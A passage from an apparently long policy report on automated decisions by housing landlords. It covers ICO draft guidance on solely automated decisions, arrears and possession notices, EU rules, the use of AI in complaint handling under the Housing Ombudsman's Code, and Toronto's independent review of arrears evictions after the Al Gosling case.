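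Few organisations think they make solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many describe their systems as "decision support" and takes this to mean that people remain involved. The label alone is little evidence of that, and landlords could misjudge their own systems as some employers have. Arnold & Porter report that the ICO found several employers who didn't realise, or didn't acknowledge, that their recruitment tools were making solely automated decisions.

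### No final guidance or code yet

All of these tests come from draft guidance that the ICO published on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO consultation page, 2026). Arnold & Porter expected a final version in the summer, but the ICO's *Technology* page, which lists planned guidance, now gives "Winter 2026". The ICO still called the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. No final version had appeared by early December.

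The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, though it still uses the initials ICO (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter expect to take effect in 2027. The code will carry more weight than ordinary guidance because courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant. To inform the code, the regulator has also asked for evidence about AI agents, including how they make automated decisions, and accepted responses until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The code may therefore cover products like Unify's, which agree repayment plans with tenants without an officer, in more detail.

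### Applying the test to arrears and complaints

The table applies the draft test to four steps that software could take without a person reviewing the case.

| Step | Does the system make a decision? | Is the effect significant? | Do the safeguards apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder text sent under a fixed rule | Probably not | Rarely | Probably not |
| Possession notice triggered by a model | Yes | Very probably | Very probably |
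| Complaint rejected by a language model | Yes | Often | Often |
| Possession notice triggered by a fixed rule | Unclear | Very probably | Unclear |

A reminder text is a routine step, so its effect would rarely be significant even if a model chose who received one. But the ICO warns that a decision with little impact on most people can have a significant effect on someone at risk. This warning should cover people like Haringey's tenant, who said that repeated letters about a debt he didn't owe made him no longer want to live. If a landlord can't reliably identify such people, the ICO advises applying the safeguards to all these decisions.

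A model that decides when to serve a possession notice evaluates the tenant's personal information, much like the software in the ICO's example of a lettings platform that decides who may rent a high-value property. The notice probably has a significant effect even though only a court can order eviction, because it lets the landlord start court proceedings in which the judge normally has no discretion under Ground 8. The ICO also counts enforcement actions such as fines among decisions with legal effects, and lists access to housing among the interests a significant decision may affect.

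If an officer studies the case and can refuse the notice, the decision is not solely automated and the safeguards no longer apply. The tenant gets a proper review before the notice instead of a right to ask for one afterwards. A tenant is worst off when the landlord wrongly treats an officer's quick click as meaningful involvement, because they get no real review before the notice and the landlord doesn't tell them they can demand one afterwards.

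Rejecting a complaint is harder to classify because complaints vary so much in importance. Rejecting one about a late reply to an email may change very little, but rejecting one about missing payments may lead to a possession notice, even though the tenant can still ask for a second-stage review or go to the Ombudsman. The software can't assess how serious a complaint is before processing it, so a landlord that automated rejections would be safest applying the safeguards to all of them.

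Complaints also often mention health. A landlord whose language model rejects a complaint saying "your letters are making my depression worse" has probably used health data in a decision, perhaps without intending to. The ICO gives a similar example of a fraud detection system that isn't meant to use health data but sometimes does because it processes so many records. The organisation must still satisfy Article 22B. Automatically rejecting complaints may therefore be harder to justify than automatically issuing a notice based only on payments, although the notice does more harm.

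### When a fixed rule serves the notice

Suppose a housing association programs its system to serve a Ground 8 notice whenever a tenant who pays weekly owes eight weeks' rent. No model scores the tenant, and no officer looks at the case. Under the ICO's draft, a system makes a decision only if it assesses someone's data in some way, and carrying out a rule that a person fixed beforehand is not enough. The draft gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has a system that accepts or rejects them, where the human made the decision by choosing the cards.

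If the same reasoning covers the arrears rule, then whoever set the eight-week threshold made the decision to serve every later notice, and Article 22C would not apply. Under this law, a tenant could demand an explanation and a human review if a model triggered the notice, but not if the eight-week rule did. A landlord could therefore avoid the safeguards by buying simpler software that applies a fixed rule.

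There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The arrears rule depends on a balance that the landlord calculates from one tenant's charges and payments, and may get wrong, whereas whether a shop takes a certain card has nothing to do with the customer's circumstances. The ICO also says that designing a system is not meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a particular person. The same reasoning seems to apply to setting a threshold in 2024 for a notice in 2026.

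The lateness example also suggests that a fixed rule can produce an automated decision. The clocking-in system applies a fixed rule when it flags an employee who has been late "on a defined number of occasions". The ICO explains that the case is acceptable because a manager reviewed the data and took the decision. It would not have needed to mention the manager if a fixed rule could never produce an automated decision.

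The ICO has a sensible reason for leaving out simple rules, since otherwise many ordinary programs that compare a number with a limit would count as making decisions. But the safeguards would not apply to most of those programs anyway, because their effects are minor, unlike those of an automatic possession notice. The ICO could cover such notices in its final guidance by saying that a fixed rule can produce a decision when it uses a person's own data and has a significant effect.

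Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect, but it gives them no express power to define a "decision". Until the regulator or a court clarifies what counts as a decision, a landlord would be unwise to assume that its fixed rules are exempt, though a tenant might not be able to prove that they aren't.

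### Why a person should decide anyway

UK data protection law doesn't ban automating material decisions outright, so a landlord that wants people to make those decisions needs other reasons. One comes from possession law, because a landlord can properly consider a tenant's reply under the pre-action protocol only if someone can change the landlord's plans in response.

Another reason to check notices before they are sent is that Article 22C lets the tenant challenge a notice only after receiving it. By then, the landlord may already have frightened them and begun the notice period that leads to a court claim. At Notting Hill Genesis, checking for the payment the tenant had promised would have corrected the amount before the notice went out. This argument depends on the quality of the check, though, and a program might do that particular check more reliably than a person.

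Public opinion is a weaker argument for human decisions. A survey cited in the ICO's impact assessment found that 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input. This is a reason for landlords to explain how they make decisions, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions about arrears than software does.

### The European Union's stricter rule

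The EU has kept the original Article 22, with its general ban and its exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea back to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities have read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. An EU landlord that wanted software to serve notices would therefore need an exception before it started. Under the UK rules, a landlord needs one only if it uses special category data.

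The EU's Court of Justice has also extended the article to companies that supply scores. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, about a German credit agency, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Suppose a supplier scores tenants for a landlord, and the landlord's staff serve a notice on nearly everyone with a high score. Under *SCHUFA*, the supplier may have made an automated decision by producing the score, even though the landlord's staff signed the notice. UK courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came after Brexit. Under the ICO's draft, a decision also counts as automated if staff always follow a score, because they are not meaningfully involved, but the landlord is answerable for it.

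In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. Rijo notes that an organisation claiming a trade secret must put the claim to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. A supplier that kept its scoring method from landlords, as Mobysoft did in Camden, would find it harder to keep the method secret if an EU landlord used the scores to make automated decisions.

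These rules may change. On 21 October, EU member states agreed a position on amending the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for "high-risk" systems, but it is unclear whether these cover arrears tools. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III doesn't mention rent collection. It does include credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. A model that predicts whether a tenant will pay resembles a credit score, though a landlord could reply that it isn't lending money. The list also includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential public benefits and services. A city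 that used a model to decide which social tenants to evict might be covered if social housing counts as such a service. A program that only applies the eight-week rule would probably be outside the Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that automatically carry out rules set solely by people.

The rules for tools that do qualify as high-risk were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which would normally include arrears software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Until then, a tenant in the EU who wants to challenge an automated notice has to rely mainly on Article 22.

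## Complaint outcomes and the use of AI in complaint teams

A landlord whose software rejects complaints may owe tenants an explanation and a human review under data protection law. Social landlords in England must also follow the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*, which became statutory on 1 April 2024. The Code doesn't mention AI, so the landlord has the same duties whether an officer or a language model drafts the reply. Software can perform some of these duties well, such as meeting deadlines, but others depend on a person willing to find their own employer at fault.

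### What the Code requires

The Code defines a complaint as "an expression of dissatisfaction, however made" about what the landlord, its staff or its contractors have done or failed to do. Tenants don't have to use the word "complaint", and they can complain to any member of staff. A request to put something right is a service request, not a complaint, but staff must raise a complaint once the tenant expresses dissatisfaction with the response, even if the work is still under way.

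At the first stage, staff have five working days to acknowledge the complaint and another 10 to send a full reply. At the second stage, they have five to acknowledge the escalation and another 20 to reply. They may extend the first reply by 10 working days and the second by 20, or longer with good reason. A tenant who escalates immediately should have a final answer within 40 working days, or 70 if the landlord uses both extensions in full. The landlord may not add a third stage or an informal "stage 0", or make tenants explain why they want a second review.

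Landlords must give the complaints officer access to staff at every level and the authority to settle disputes. Without that authority, an officer could do little more than pass on the repairs team's version of events. At both stages of a complaint, whoever handles it must act independently, keep an open mind, let the tenant explain their side and consider all the relevant evidence. A different person must handle the second stage.

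AI could weaken the second review without breaking this rule. Suppose different officers sign the first and second replies, but the same program wrote both from the same case summary. If the summary left out a phone call, both replies probably will too. The second officer should therefore start from the original records and the tenant's own words. Many second-stage reviews are already poor. Richard Blakeway, then the Ombudsman, said in the Housing Ombudsman's *New Ombudsman report identifies lessons from monitoring the Complaint Handling Code* (2026) that landlords have twice as long for this stage, "but too often the review is inadequate".

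### Which tasks software can take on

| Task | Software can do | Software can prepare | A person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Confirm that the message has arrived | A draft description of the complaint | Whether the description covers everything the tenant raised |
| Deadline tracking | Count working days and warn staff | A letter extending the deadline | Whether there is a good reason to extend |
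| File retrieval | Collect records from several systems | A timeline linked to each record | What is missing and where else to look |
| Classification | Log a complaint when the tenant asks for one | A suggested label for other messages | That a message is not a complaint |
| Exclusion | Check dates and whether anyone has filed a court claim | A list of possible grounds | Whether to refuse this complaint |
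| Finding of fault | Nothing | A list of the evidence on each point | What happened and whether the landlord was at fault |
| Remedy | Track promised payments and repairs | Awards in similar cases | What would put things right for this tenant |

An automatic receipt is useful, but it isn't the acknowledgement the Code requires, because it doesn't define the complaint. The Ombudsman found that this definition was a common weakness in landlords' policies. The definition matters because the landlord must answer every point in it. If a tenant writes that an engineer has failed to turn up for the third time and that they have lost another day's pay, a program might define the complaint as "missed boiler appointment". The landlord could then answer everything in the definition without addressing the two earlier missed appointments or the lost pay. Asking the tenant to confirm the definition would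 catch these omissions.

Software is very good at tracking deadlines, but most landlords have little left to gain there. In Scottish Housing News' *Housemark: Complaints satisfaction remains below 40% despite timely responses*, which covers 185 landlords, the median landlord answered 95.9% of first-stage complaints on time, but median satisfaction with complaint handling was 36.8%. Before the Code became statutory, landlords met about 84% of their deadlines, according to Scottish Housing News' *Resident satisfaction lags behind sector improvements, finds Housemark*, and satisfaction has barely risen since. Faster replies won't help much if tenants are unhappy mainly with what the replies say.

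AI is probably more useful for retrieving files. An officer may have to search the repairs system, the rent account, the phone log and several inboxes, which software can do in seconds. But it can retrieve only what staff have recorded, and records are often poor. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, only 42.2% of housing staff agreed that they could trust the accuracy of the data they used. An officer who knows that a contractor always photographs completed jobs will notice a missing photograph, but software will flag it only if someone has set it up to check.

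Under the Code, a landlord may refuse a complaint if legal proceedings have started, meaning that someone has filed a claim at court. A tenant who has received only a possession notice can therefore still complain. A program that refused complaints from every account marked "legal action" would turn away tenants who were disputing a balance while there was still time to prevent a court claim.

A landlord may also refuse a complaint about something that happened more than 12 months ago, but it must count the 12 months from the date the tenant became aware of the problem if that was later. In the Housing for Women case, the earliest missing payment was 19 months old when the tenant complained, but she had known about it for less than three months. A program would find the age of the missing payment in the rent account, but not how long she had known about it. Even when an exclusion applies,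 the landlord must consider the individual circumstances.

A remedy must reflect how the failure affected the tenant, so an average from past cases is only a starting point. *Housing Ombudsman's Annual Complaints Review finds landlords resolving more issues before they escalate* (Preddy, 2026) reports that the Ombudsman's average award was £703 per upheld case in 2025–26. Haringey's tenant needed someone to stop the letters, and money would have been a poor substitute. The Code's remedies include changing a decision, correcting a record and changing a procedure, and an officer needs authority over other teams to offer any of these.

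### When a complaint is logged as a service request

When a landlord labels a complaint as a service request, the tenant loses the deadlines, the reasoned decision and the second review, and has no final reply to take to the Ombudsman. The label is therefore a material decision, even though applying it seems routine. The tenant would be better off if the landlord had openly refused the complaint, because it would then have had to explain why and tell them they could challenge the refusal. Landlords must also publish a summary of the types of complaint they refuse, but misclassified complaints won't appear in it.

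Mislabelling complaints as service requests also makes the landlord look better. Suppose a landlord receives 100 complaints and would answer all but the ten hardest on time. If its software labels those ten as service requests, the landlord will report 90 complaints, all answered on time.

Surveys suggest that landlords miss many complaints, though they don't show how many. Housemark notes that 25% of tenants surveyed in 2025–26 said they had complained. Cheshire West and Chester Council recorded 102.3 first-stage complaints per 1,000 homes that year. If its tenants matched the national figure, about 250 in every 1,000 would say they had complained. The housing association bpha reports in its *Tenant Satisfaction Measures* that it often finds more customers saying they have complained than it has formal complaints on record. Some of these tenants may have reported a fault and called it a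 complaint. But the Ombudsman's policy reviews found that landlords often fail to recognise continuing dissatisfaction with a service request as a complaint.

When software logs a complaint as a service request, the tenant may lose their route to redress. This is much more serious than the opposite mistake, which wastes some of an officer's time. Landlords should therefore let software open a complaint by itself but have a person confirm any decision not to treat an unhappy message as a complaint.

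The Code also offers a way to rely less on software to identify complaints, because landlords must give tenants the choice to complain whenever they express dissatisfaction. The program could ask tenants whether they want to complain when it replies to any message that might express dissatisfaction, including "still waiting for the plumber". The reply would have to explain briefly how a complaint differs from a repair request, since a tenant who only wants the plumber to come may think that saying no will speed up the repair. Under the Code, staff must continue with the repair either way.

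### A missed appointment and a disputed phone call

An invented case shows how a well-written draft can lead to the wrong decision. A tenant reports a broken boiler, and the landlord books an engineer for the morning of 10 March. She takes unpaid leave, but nobody comes, so she complains. The repairs file contains a staff note: "Called tenant 9 March, moved to 12 March, tenant agreed." The tenant insists that nobody called her.

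A language model with access to the complaint and the repairs file might produce this draft:

> I am sorry for the frustration this has caused. We called you on 9 March and you agreed to move the appointment to 12 March, when our engineer repaired your boiler. I have therefore not upheld your complaint, but I understand how difficult it is to be without heating.

The draft is polite and clear, and every date in it matches the file, but it presents the disputed call as an established fact. An officer who checks it against the repairs file will find the note and may well approve the letter. Checking for invented facts wouldn't catch the problem either, because the model has accurately repeated a real record.

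The phone system's call log could settle the dispute. Suppose it shows an eleven-second call to a number that the tenant had asked the landlord to replace in January. Whatever the member of staff meant by the note, the tenant can't have agreed to a new appointment in that call. The landlord missed the appointment it had made with her and should uphold the complaint, apologise and consider her lost pay.

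A more useful program would start by listing the facts the decision depends on, the source for each, and whether the tenant disputes it, before drafting anything. The entry for the call would show that the only source is a staff note, which the tenant disputes and no phone record supports. The officer would then know what to look for. If the landlord has no phone records, as Peabody had none for about ten months, the officer can ask the colleague who wrote the note what they remember, speak to the tenant, and decide whose account is more likely. The reply should then admit that the evidence is incomplete.

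Staff were already using ChatGPT or Copilot for complaint letters when Williams and colleagues did their interviews in late 2024 and early 2025. Staff said they used the tools "to remove any bias" and make the correspondence less heated. That can help when an officer is annoyed with a tenant, but a tool that makes a letter calmer can also make it vaguer. For example, changing "we failed to turn up" to "the appointment did not take place" removes the admission of fault.

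Sympathetic wording has limits too. Property118's *Social housing landlords urged to overhaul complaint systems* (2026) reports research by the consultancy Campbell Tickell in which empathy in complaint handling was the strongest predictor of tenant satisfaction. A language model can easily add a sentence about how difficult it is to be without heating. The tenant in the example would probably find it insulting, because the same letter tells her she agreed to something she had never heard of.

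### How a landlord could test a model

Published tests of language models on housing complaints, whether for sorting messages or drafting replies, are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns the scoring of housing applications. Williams and colleagues describe a housing provider that tried using an AI model for this task, but the model treated the same data in significantly different ways on different occasions. The provider did not fully understand why and suspended the tool.

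Models have improved much since then, but a landlord could check its own model for this fault in an afternoon by submitting the same complaint twenty times. It could also add spelling mistakes to complaints or rewrite them in simple English, keeping the facts the same, and see whether the labels change. This matters because the tenants who find it hardest to write a clear complaint may also be the least likely to challenge a wrong label.

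To test how well software identifies complaints, a landlord could have two experienced officers separately label 1,000 old messages and discuss any they disagree on. The landlord would then count how many of the agreed complaints the software missed. If 60 of the messages are complaints and the software finds 45, it has missed a quarter of them, though it may have labelled 98.5% of all messages correctly.

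Testing drafts is harder, because a reply can match the file and still be wrong about what happened. The landlord could use old cases in which the second-stage review or the Ombudsman overturned the first decision. It would give the model only the records that the first officer had, then check whether the draft repeats the original mistake or points out the gap in the evidence. Testing only cases with undisputed facts would teach the landlord little, because almost any draft would be adequate for them.

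### More complaints, and longer ones

Tenants' use of AI may be adding to the pressure on complaint teams. In an October 2025 Housing Today article about whether landlords' complaint teams were ready for AI, Blakeway reported a sharp increase in referrals that August and said he had heard that residents might be using AI to escalate complaints. He warned landlords that AI could save time but was "not a magic wand" and could not overcome a flawed operating model. One landlord had not updated its complaints policy since 1995, so a language model that followed it would only help staff apply outdated rules faster.

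Blakeway's warning also applies to how landlords divide complaint work. In July 2026 he said that a fully decentralised complaints model, with no central team, posed risks and made it harder for landlords to act on what they learn from complaints. If each team at such a landlord gets its own drafting tool, tenants may get quicker replies, but nobody will notice if 40 replies apologise for the same contractor.

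The Property Ombudsman, a separate scheme for complaints about estate and letting agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) attributes the rise to AI, greater awareness of consumer rights and housing reform, so it is impossible to tell how much AI contributed. The scheme now receives more complaints that look professional and cite legislation, but some overlook important facts or misunderstand the law.

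Letting agents are more openly critical of complaints written with AI. In Property Investor Today's *Warning of spike in complex AI complaints*, Greg Tsuman, a past president of the agents' trade body ARLA Propertymark, says that his staff spend time on long complaints that are sometimes groundless, because AI "can tell you what you want to hear". Ben Stokes, the body's president-elect, has seen complaints that treat earlier bills, such as the Renters' Reform Bill, as law. Loc (2026), in *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice*, lends this some support, reporting that three AI tools compared by the estate agency 1st Avenue gave different advice on costs, tenancy rules and safety checks. An estate agency has an interest in that result, but landlords should take it seriously because their own staff may be using the same tools to write the replies.

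Tsuman wants the Property Ombudsman to make people disclose whether they used AI to write a complaint. Disclosure would do very little to help an officer judge whether the complaint was true, because a tenant with dyslexia might use AI to describe a real leak and another tenant might exaggerate without it. Social landlords would also find such a rule hard to reconcile with a Code that covers dissatisfaction "however made". Tsuman accepts that AI can make a complaint clearer and that using it shouldn't stop a complaint from going ahead. His firm uses AI to analyse long complaints and leaves the response to people, which is sensible as long as someone also reads the original.

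The counterargument is that AI lets people use rights that were previously too much trouble to use. The Wargrave tenants, who couldn't afford a lawyer, used it in their successful appeal. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a private tenant in London who used AI to help challenge a rent increase of £17.92 a month. The tribunal rejected the increase and cut his existing rent by about $279 (roughly £210) a month. Successes like these attract attention, so they don't show how often AI-assisted challenges succeed.

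Complaint volumes may keep rising because AI could make complaining easier. Loosemore (2026), in *Why the Government's flagship rent policy won't survive contact with AI*, estimates that only about 0.1% of private tenants challenge a rent increase, although doing so usually makes financial sense. A 4% increase on a monthly rent of £1,500 is £60. Tenants don't pay the increase while the tribunal decides, which takes more than four months on average, so even a tenant with a weak case can save £240 for a £47 fee. Loosemore argues that hassle deters most people and that AI agents will remove it. They may also remove the hassle of complaining to a social landlord, which is free, although complainants don't benefit from delay as tenants challenging a rent increase do.

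The Housing Ombudsman's figures don't suggest that AI has caused a large rise in groundless complaints, at least among those the Ombudsman investigates. Such a rise should have led to many more rejections. The Ombudsman investigated thousands more cases in 2025–26 than in the previous year and upheld 62% of complaints, down from 71%. Part of that drop came from a change in method, without which the rate would have fallen from 68% to 65%. Findings of no maladministration, where the landlord had acted properly, rose from 13% to 17%. Preddy attributes the lower uphold rate to landlords putting more problems right early, but a few more weak complaints would have a similar effect. Landlords may see more groundless complaints at the first stage.

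The Code was also meant to produce some of this increase. Recorded complaints to UK social landlords have risen 90% since April 2023, according to Housemark. Housing Today's *Repairs and maintenance services post strongest improvements while gas safety falls 15 percentage points* reports that first-stage complaint rates rose 11.6% in a year and second-stage rates 32.9%, which Housemark attributes to better recording and more confident tenants. It is much harder to log a message as a service request when the tenant has followed an AI tool's suggestion to write "I wish to make a formal complaint under the Code". If landlords had been missing complaints like these, they should already have been doing the extra work.

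### Did AI cut complaints by a third?

Complaints are rising across the sector, but a week after Housemark's Data and AI Summit in Birmingham on 10 November 2026, Scottish Housing News reported that delegates had heard from landlords whose AI models "have helped cut tenant complaints by a third". Housemark (2026) had advertised a session on "predictive analytics for complaint prevention" with Ian Kelly of Plus Dane Housing and David Parkforth of Onward Homes. The claim is therefore probably about predictive software, which identifies tenants who are likely to complain so that staff can help them first, but doesn't decide complaints.

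In its summary of the summit, Housemark credits the two speakers with practical examples of preventing complaints but gives no figures. Onward reports in an undated update that more of its customers complained during the quarter. This doesn't disprove the claim that complaints fell by a third, since the update may predate the model and the fall may have been at Plus Dane, or in one type of complaint. To assess the claim, a landlord would need to know which complaints the speakers counted, over what period, and what they were compared with.

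VIVID, another housing association, has described a similar model in more detail. According to Housing Technology's *VIVID’s award-winning predictive AI for customer experience*, one program reads repair descriptions, engineers' notes and boiler error codes to find recurring faults. A second program uses customers' repair history and contacts with the landlord to estimate how likely each is to complain. A team from repairs, customer service and data then takes over the riskiest cases. VIVID's *The sector needs to up the pace on harnessing artificial intelligence* adds that the model also uses known signs of vulnerability, and that staff find plain-English explanations far more helpful than complex scores.

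VIVID's model has flagged 500 high-risk cases, of which fewer than 1% became complaints. The team's effect depends on how many would have become complaints without intervention. If 20% would have, the team prevented at least 95 complaints. If 1% would have, the team may have prevented none, and the model was bad at identifying people who were going to complain. VIVID could estimate this rate by running the model on cases from before the launch and counting how many of those it flagged led to complaints. The fall in repeat gas repairs from 17% to 9% is more persuasive because it measures failures directly, rather than the number of people who complained about them. VIVID also made targeted improvements, so the fall can't all be attributed to the model.

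A fall in recorded complaints can mean that a landlord has made fewer mistakes, or fixed them before tenants became unhappy. It can also mean that things have got worse, with staff logging more complaints as service requests or tenants giving up on complaining. Under the Code, low volumes are a possible sign that residents are unable to complain. Landlords that now advertise their AI by how few complaints they receive are giving staff a reason to record fewer complaints.

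A landlord can separate these explanations by comparing its own complaint count with its tenant survey. If recorded complaints fall by a third and the share of tenants who say they complained also falls, tenants probably had less to complain about. If that share does not fall, the landlord has probably just recorded fewer complaints. Social landlords already collect both figures, and they could also check whether missed appointments and repeat repairs have fallen. Few seem likely to make these checks without encouragement, since 70% of respondents to Housemark's October survey did not measure AI's impact and only 5% measured it consistently, according to Scottish Housing News' *Housemark: Housing providers report efficiency with AI but cannot show financial impact*.

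Complaint prevention can also come too close to the informal stage that the Code prohibits. If the model flags a boiler that has failed twice and an engineer replaces it before the tenant says anything, both tenant and landlord benefit. But if the tenant has already said they are fed up, a friendly call from the complex cases team doesn't replace the choice to complain. They may still want compensation for three weeks in a cold home, and without a formal complaint there may be no decision for them to challenge.

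### Red lines for complaint software

Karen Doran of the Regulator of Social Housing, who called for red lines at the same summit, found the sector's innovations "inspiring" but warned of "a bit of AI fever". A workable red line for complaints would allow software to open a complaint or move it up a stage, but not to refuse, reject or close it. A landlord could build this into the system's permissions rather than rely on busy staff to remember a policy, but it wouldn't stop an officer from approving a bad draft.

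Doran also asked whether AI was helping landlords to get services to the people who need them most. Complaint-risk models may do this badly because they are trained on past complaints to predict who is likely to complain. A tenant who has stopped phoning about a bedroom that has been damp for two years may get a lower score than a neighbour who phones every week about a smaller problem. As with the accounts missing from Camden's lists, a random sample would help. Staff could ring a sample of low-scoring households with a history of repeat repairs and ask whether the last repair had worked.

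## Toronto's independent check before eviction for arrears

Al Gosling rented a studio flat from Toronto Community Housing, the city's social landlord, for 21 years. The landlord evicted him for arrears on 28 May 2009, a month before he turned 82. He may have slept in a stairwell of his old building until paramedics took him to hospital on 6 June. He then lived in shelters, developed an infection and died on 11 October.

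The landlord's board asked Patrick LeSage, a retired judge, to review the case. His *Report on the Eviction of Al Gosling and the Eviction Prevention Policy* (LeSage, 2010) proposed a new office to examine every arrears case before the landlord applied for an eviction. The Office of the Commissioner of Housing Equity grew out of that proposal and still operates in 2026. Landlords that automate arrears work can learn from the office what a second set of people can add at a late stage, whatever software the landlord uses.

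### How a missing form led to an eviction

Gosling's rent depended on his income, which he had to report every year. He didn't return the form, so the landlord withdrew his subsidy and charged him market rent. He told the tribunal that he had kept paying only the amount in his lease. The difference built up as arrears.

The landlord's letters were confusing. In May 2006, and again on 8 August, it told Gosling that his rent would rise to $555.50 a month (in Canadian dollars). Six days later it wrote that the new rent would be $469.50 from the same date, and gave the market rent as $532, which was less than the rent in the two earlier letters. In 2008 it sent him three notices of an increase to $532, the rent it was already charging. LeSage was not sure that clearer letters would have saved the tenancy, since Gosling repeatedly failed to supply the information. But about 3,000 of the landlord's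 income forms were late or incomplete every month, so his problem was common.

Before sending a case to the legal team, staff had to record on a signed checklist three attempts to contact the tenant. They also had to contact the tenant after an eviction order. However, the guidelines counted a letter as "direct contact", so a program that enforced them perfectly would have approved the eviction of a tenant who had received three letters but could not read them.

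LeSage found that staff applied the policy inconsistently. They did not regularly send the building's superintendent the list of tenants in arrears, which was meant to prompt the superintendent to knock on their doors. Monthly staff visits to seniors' buildings were due to begin by May 2009 but didn't begin at Gosling's until about September. A reorganisation had raised the number of homes under his area manager from about 2,000 to 6,000. Gosling had also named himself as his emergency contact on one of the few income forms he returned, which was a warning sign.

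The tribunal heard the case on 1 April 2009. Its adjudicator repeatedly urged Gosling to see the free legal adviser, but he refused because he had paid a man he wrongly believed was a lawyer. That man did not attend. The tribunal ordered the eviction, but delayed it until the end of April so that Gosling could get advice. It had no power to review the landlord's decision on his subsidy, so it could order his eviction for a debt without examining how the debt arose.

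Only the landlord could still correct the cause. In the nearly eight weeks between the order and the eviction, none of its staff spoke to Gosling to tell him that he could still keep his home. Under the landlord's own policy, a repayment agreement would have stopped the eviction. Months later, staff visited him at a health centre to arrange his return to the same flat, but he died before he could move back.

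### The check LeSage proposed

In LeSage's time the landlord sent about 5,000 termination notices a month and carried out about 40 evictions, 25 of them for arrears. A tenant could get a notice for owing little more than $85. Spending half an hour reviewing each notice would have taken 2,500 hours a month, the work of about 16 full-time staff.

LeSage therefore put the check later, after staff had decided to apply to the tribunal but before they passed the case to the legal team. Staff would have to send every such case to the Commissioner, who would check that they had taken all the required steps, then invite the tenant and the landlord to mediation run by outsiders. The Commissioner would also help the tenant find support from other agencies, but would not act as the tenant's advocate or investigate individual complaints.

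Putting this work outside the team that collected the rent made sense. The coordinators who managed tenants' accounts had targets for reducing arrears, and some were responsible for more than a thousand tenants. LeSage saw that the targets could conflict with finding flexible ways to keep people housed. A manager judged on the same targets would face the same conflict.

He thought it too cumbersome for both a manager and a director to review each file before an eviction, as the landlord had recently begun to require. He preferred the manager to review each case and the director to audit a sample. The Commissioner would bring the tenant into the discussion before the legal process began, which neither the manager nor the director did.

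LeSage did not say whether the Commissioner could stop an application if staff had skipped a step and the landlord still wanted to go ahead.

### Why good policies were not enough

The landlord's board accepted all 81 of LeSage's recommendations, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman released report into eviction for arrears*. But when Fiona Crean, the city's ombudsman, examined the files of 79 seniors evicted in 2011 and 2012, she found that staff were still not treating eviction as a last resort (Ombudsman Toronto, *Housing at Risk*, 2013).

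One of these tenants, "Mr. B.", owed nearly $10,000 and died of a heart attack three weeks after his eviction. City councillor Josh Matlow's website quotes Crean's finding that staff knew of his death by 29 March 2012, but the landlord kept sending him collection letters until late October.

Crean also found that the landlord had almost stopped evicting tenants for arrears after the bad publicity over Gosling. More tenants fell behind, and when enforcement resumed, many faced debts they had no hope of repaying. Pausing legal action had protected them for a while, but they also needed someone to sort out the debt in the meantime.

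### The Commissioner's office in practice

The Office of the Commissioner of Housing Equity (OCHE) gets its authority from the landlord's board. Its *Annual Report 2020* (2021) describes the office as independent and impartial, and its mandate as limited to preventing the eviction of senior and vulnerable tenants in arrears. By January 2023, the office was overseeing arrears evictions of all tenants, according to its *OCHE 2022 Work Plan Performance Appraisal* (2023).

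The Commissioner's office is only partly independent of the landlord's managers. The board appoints the Commissioner, approves the office's work plan and judges its results. An interim commissioner was in charge in January 2023, and the post was still interim in February 2026. An interim commissioner who hopes for the permanent job may find it harder to criticise the organisation that will fill it.

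Staff refer cases to the office, which asks tenants for documents, negotiates repayment agreements and makes recommendations to the landlord. In Toronto Community Housing's *TCHC Response to OCHE Bi-Annual Update* (2023), the landlord told its board what it had done about those recommendations. Under this arrangement, the office can influence the landlord's decisions but can't veto them. A manager who ignored a recommendation might have to explain why to the board, but possibly only after the tenant had lost their home.

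The most informative results concern tenants who had lost their rent subsidy, as Gosling had, or were about to lose it. The Office of the Commissioner of Housing Equity's *2023 Work Plan* (2023) reports that staff referred 120 such cases in 2022 and that the office resolved 70. Results were much worse in the family buildings than in the others.

| Type of building | Cases in 2022 | Resolved | Share resolved | Target for 2023 |
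|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 50 | 20 | 40% | 60% |
| All others | 70 | 50 | 71% | 85% |
| Total | 120 | 70 | 58% | None given |

In the unresolved family cases, tenants had stopped engaging, had not supplied documents or preferred to go to the tribunal. The first two reasons would also apply to Gosling. An independent reviewer can ask again for a missing form, but a tenant who ignored the landlord's letters may ignore the reviewer's too. For these tenants, a home visit would probably help more than another request for documents.

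### What the results cannot show

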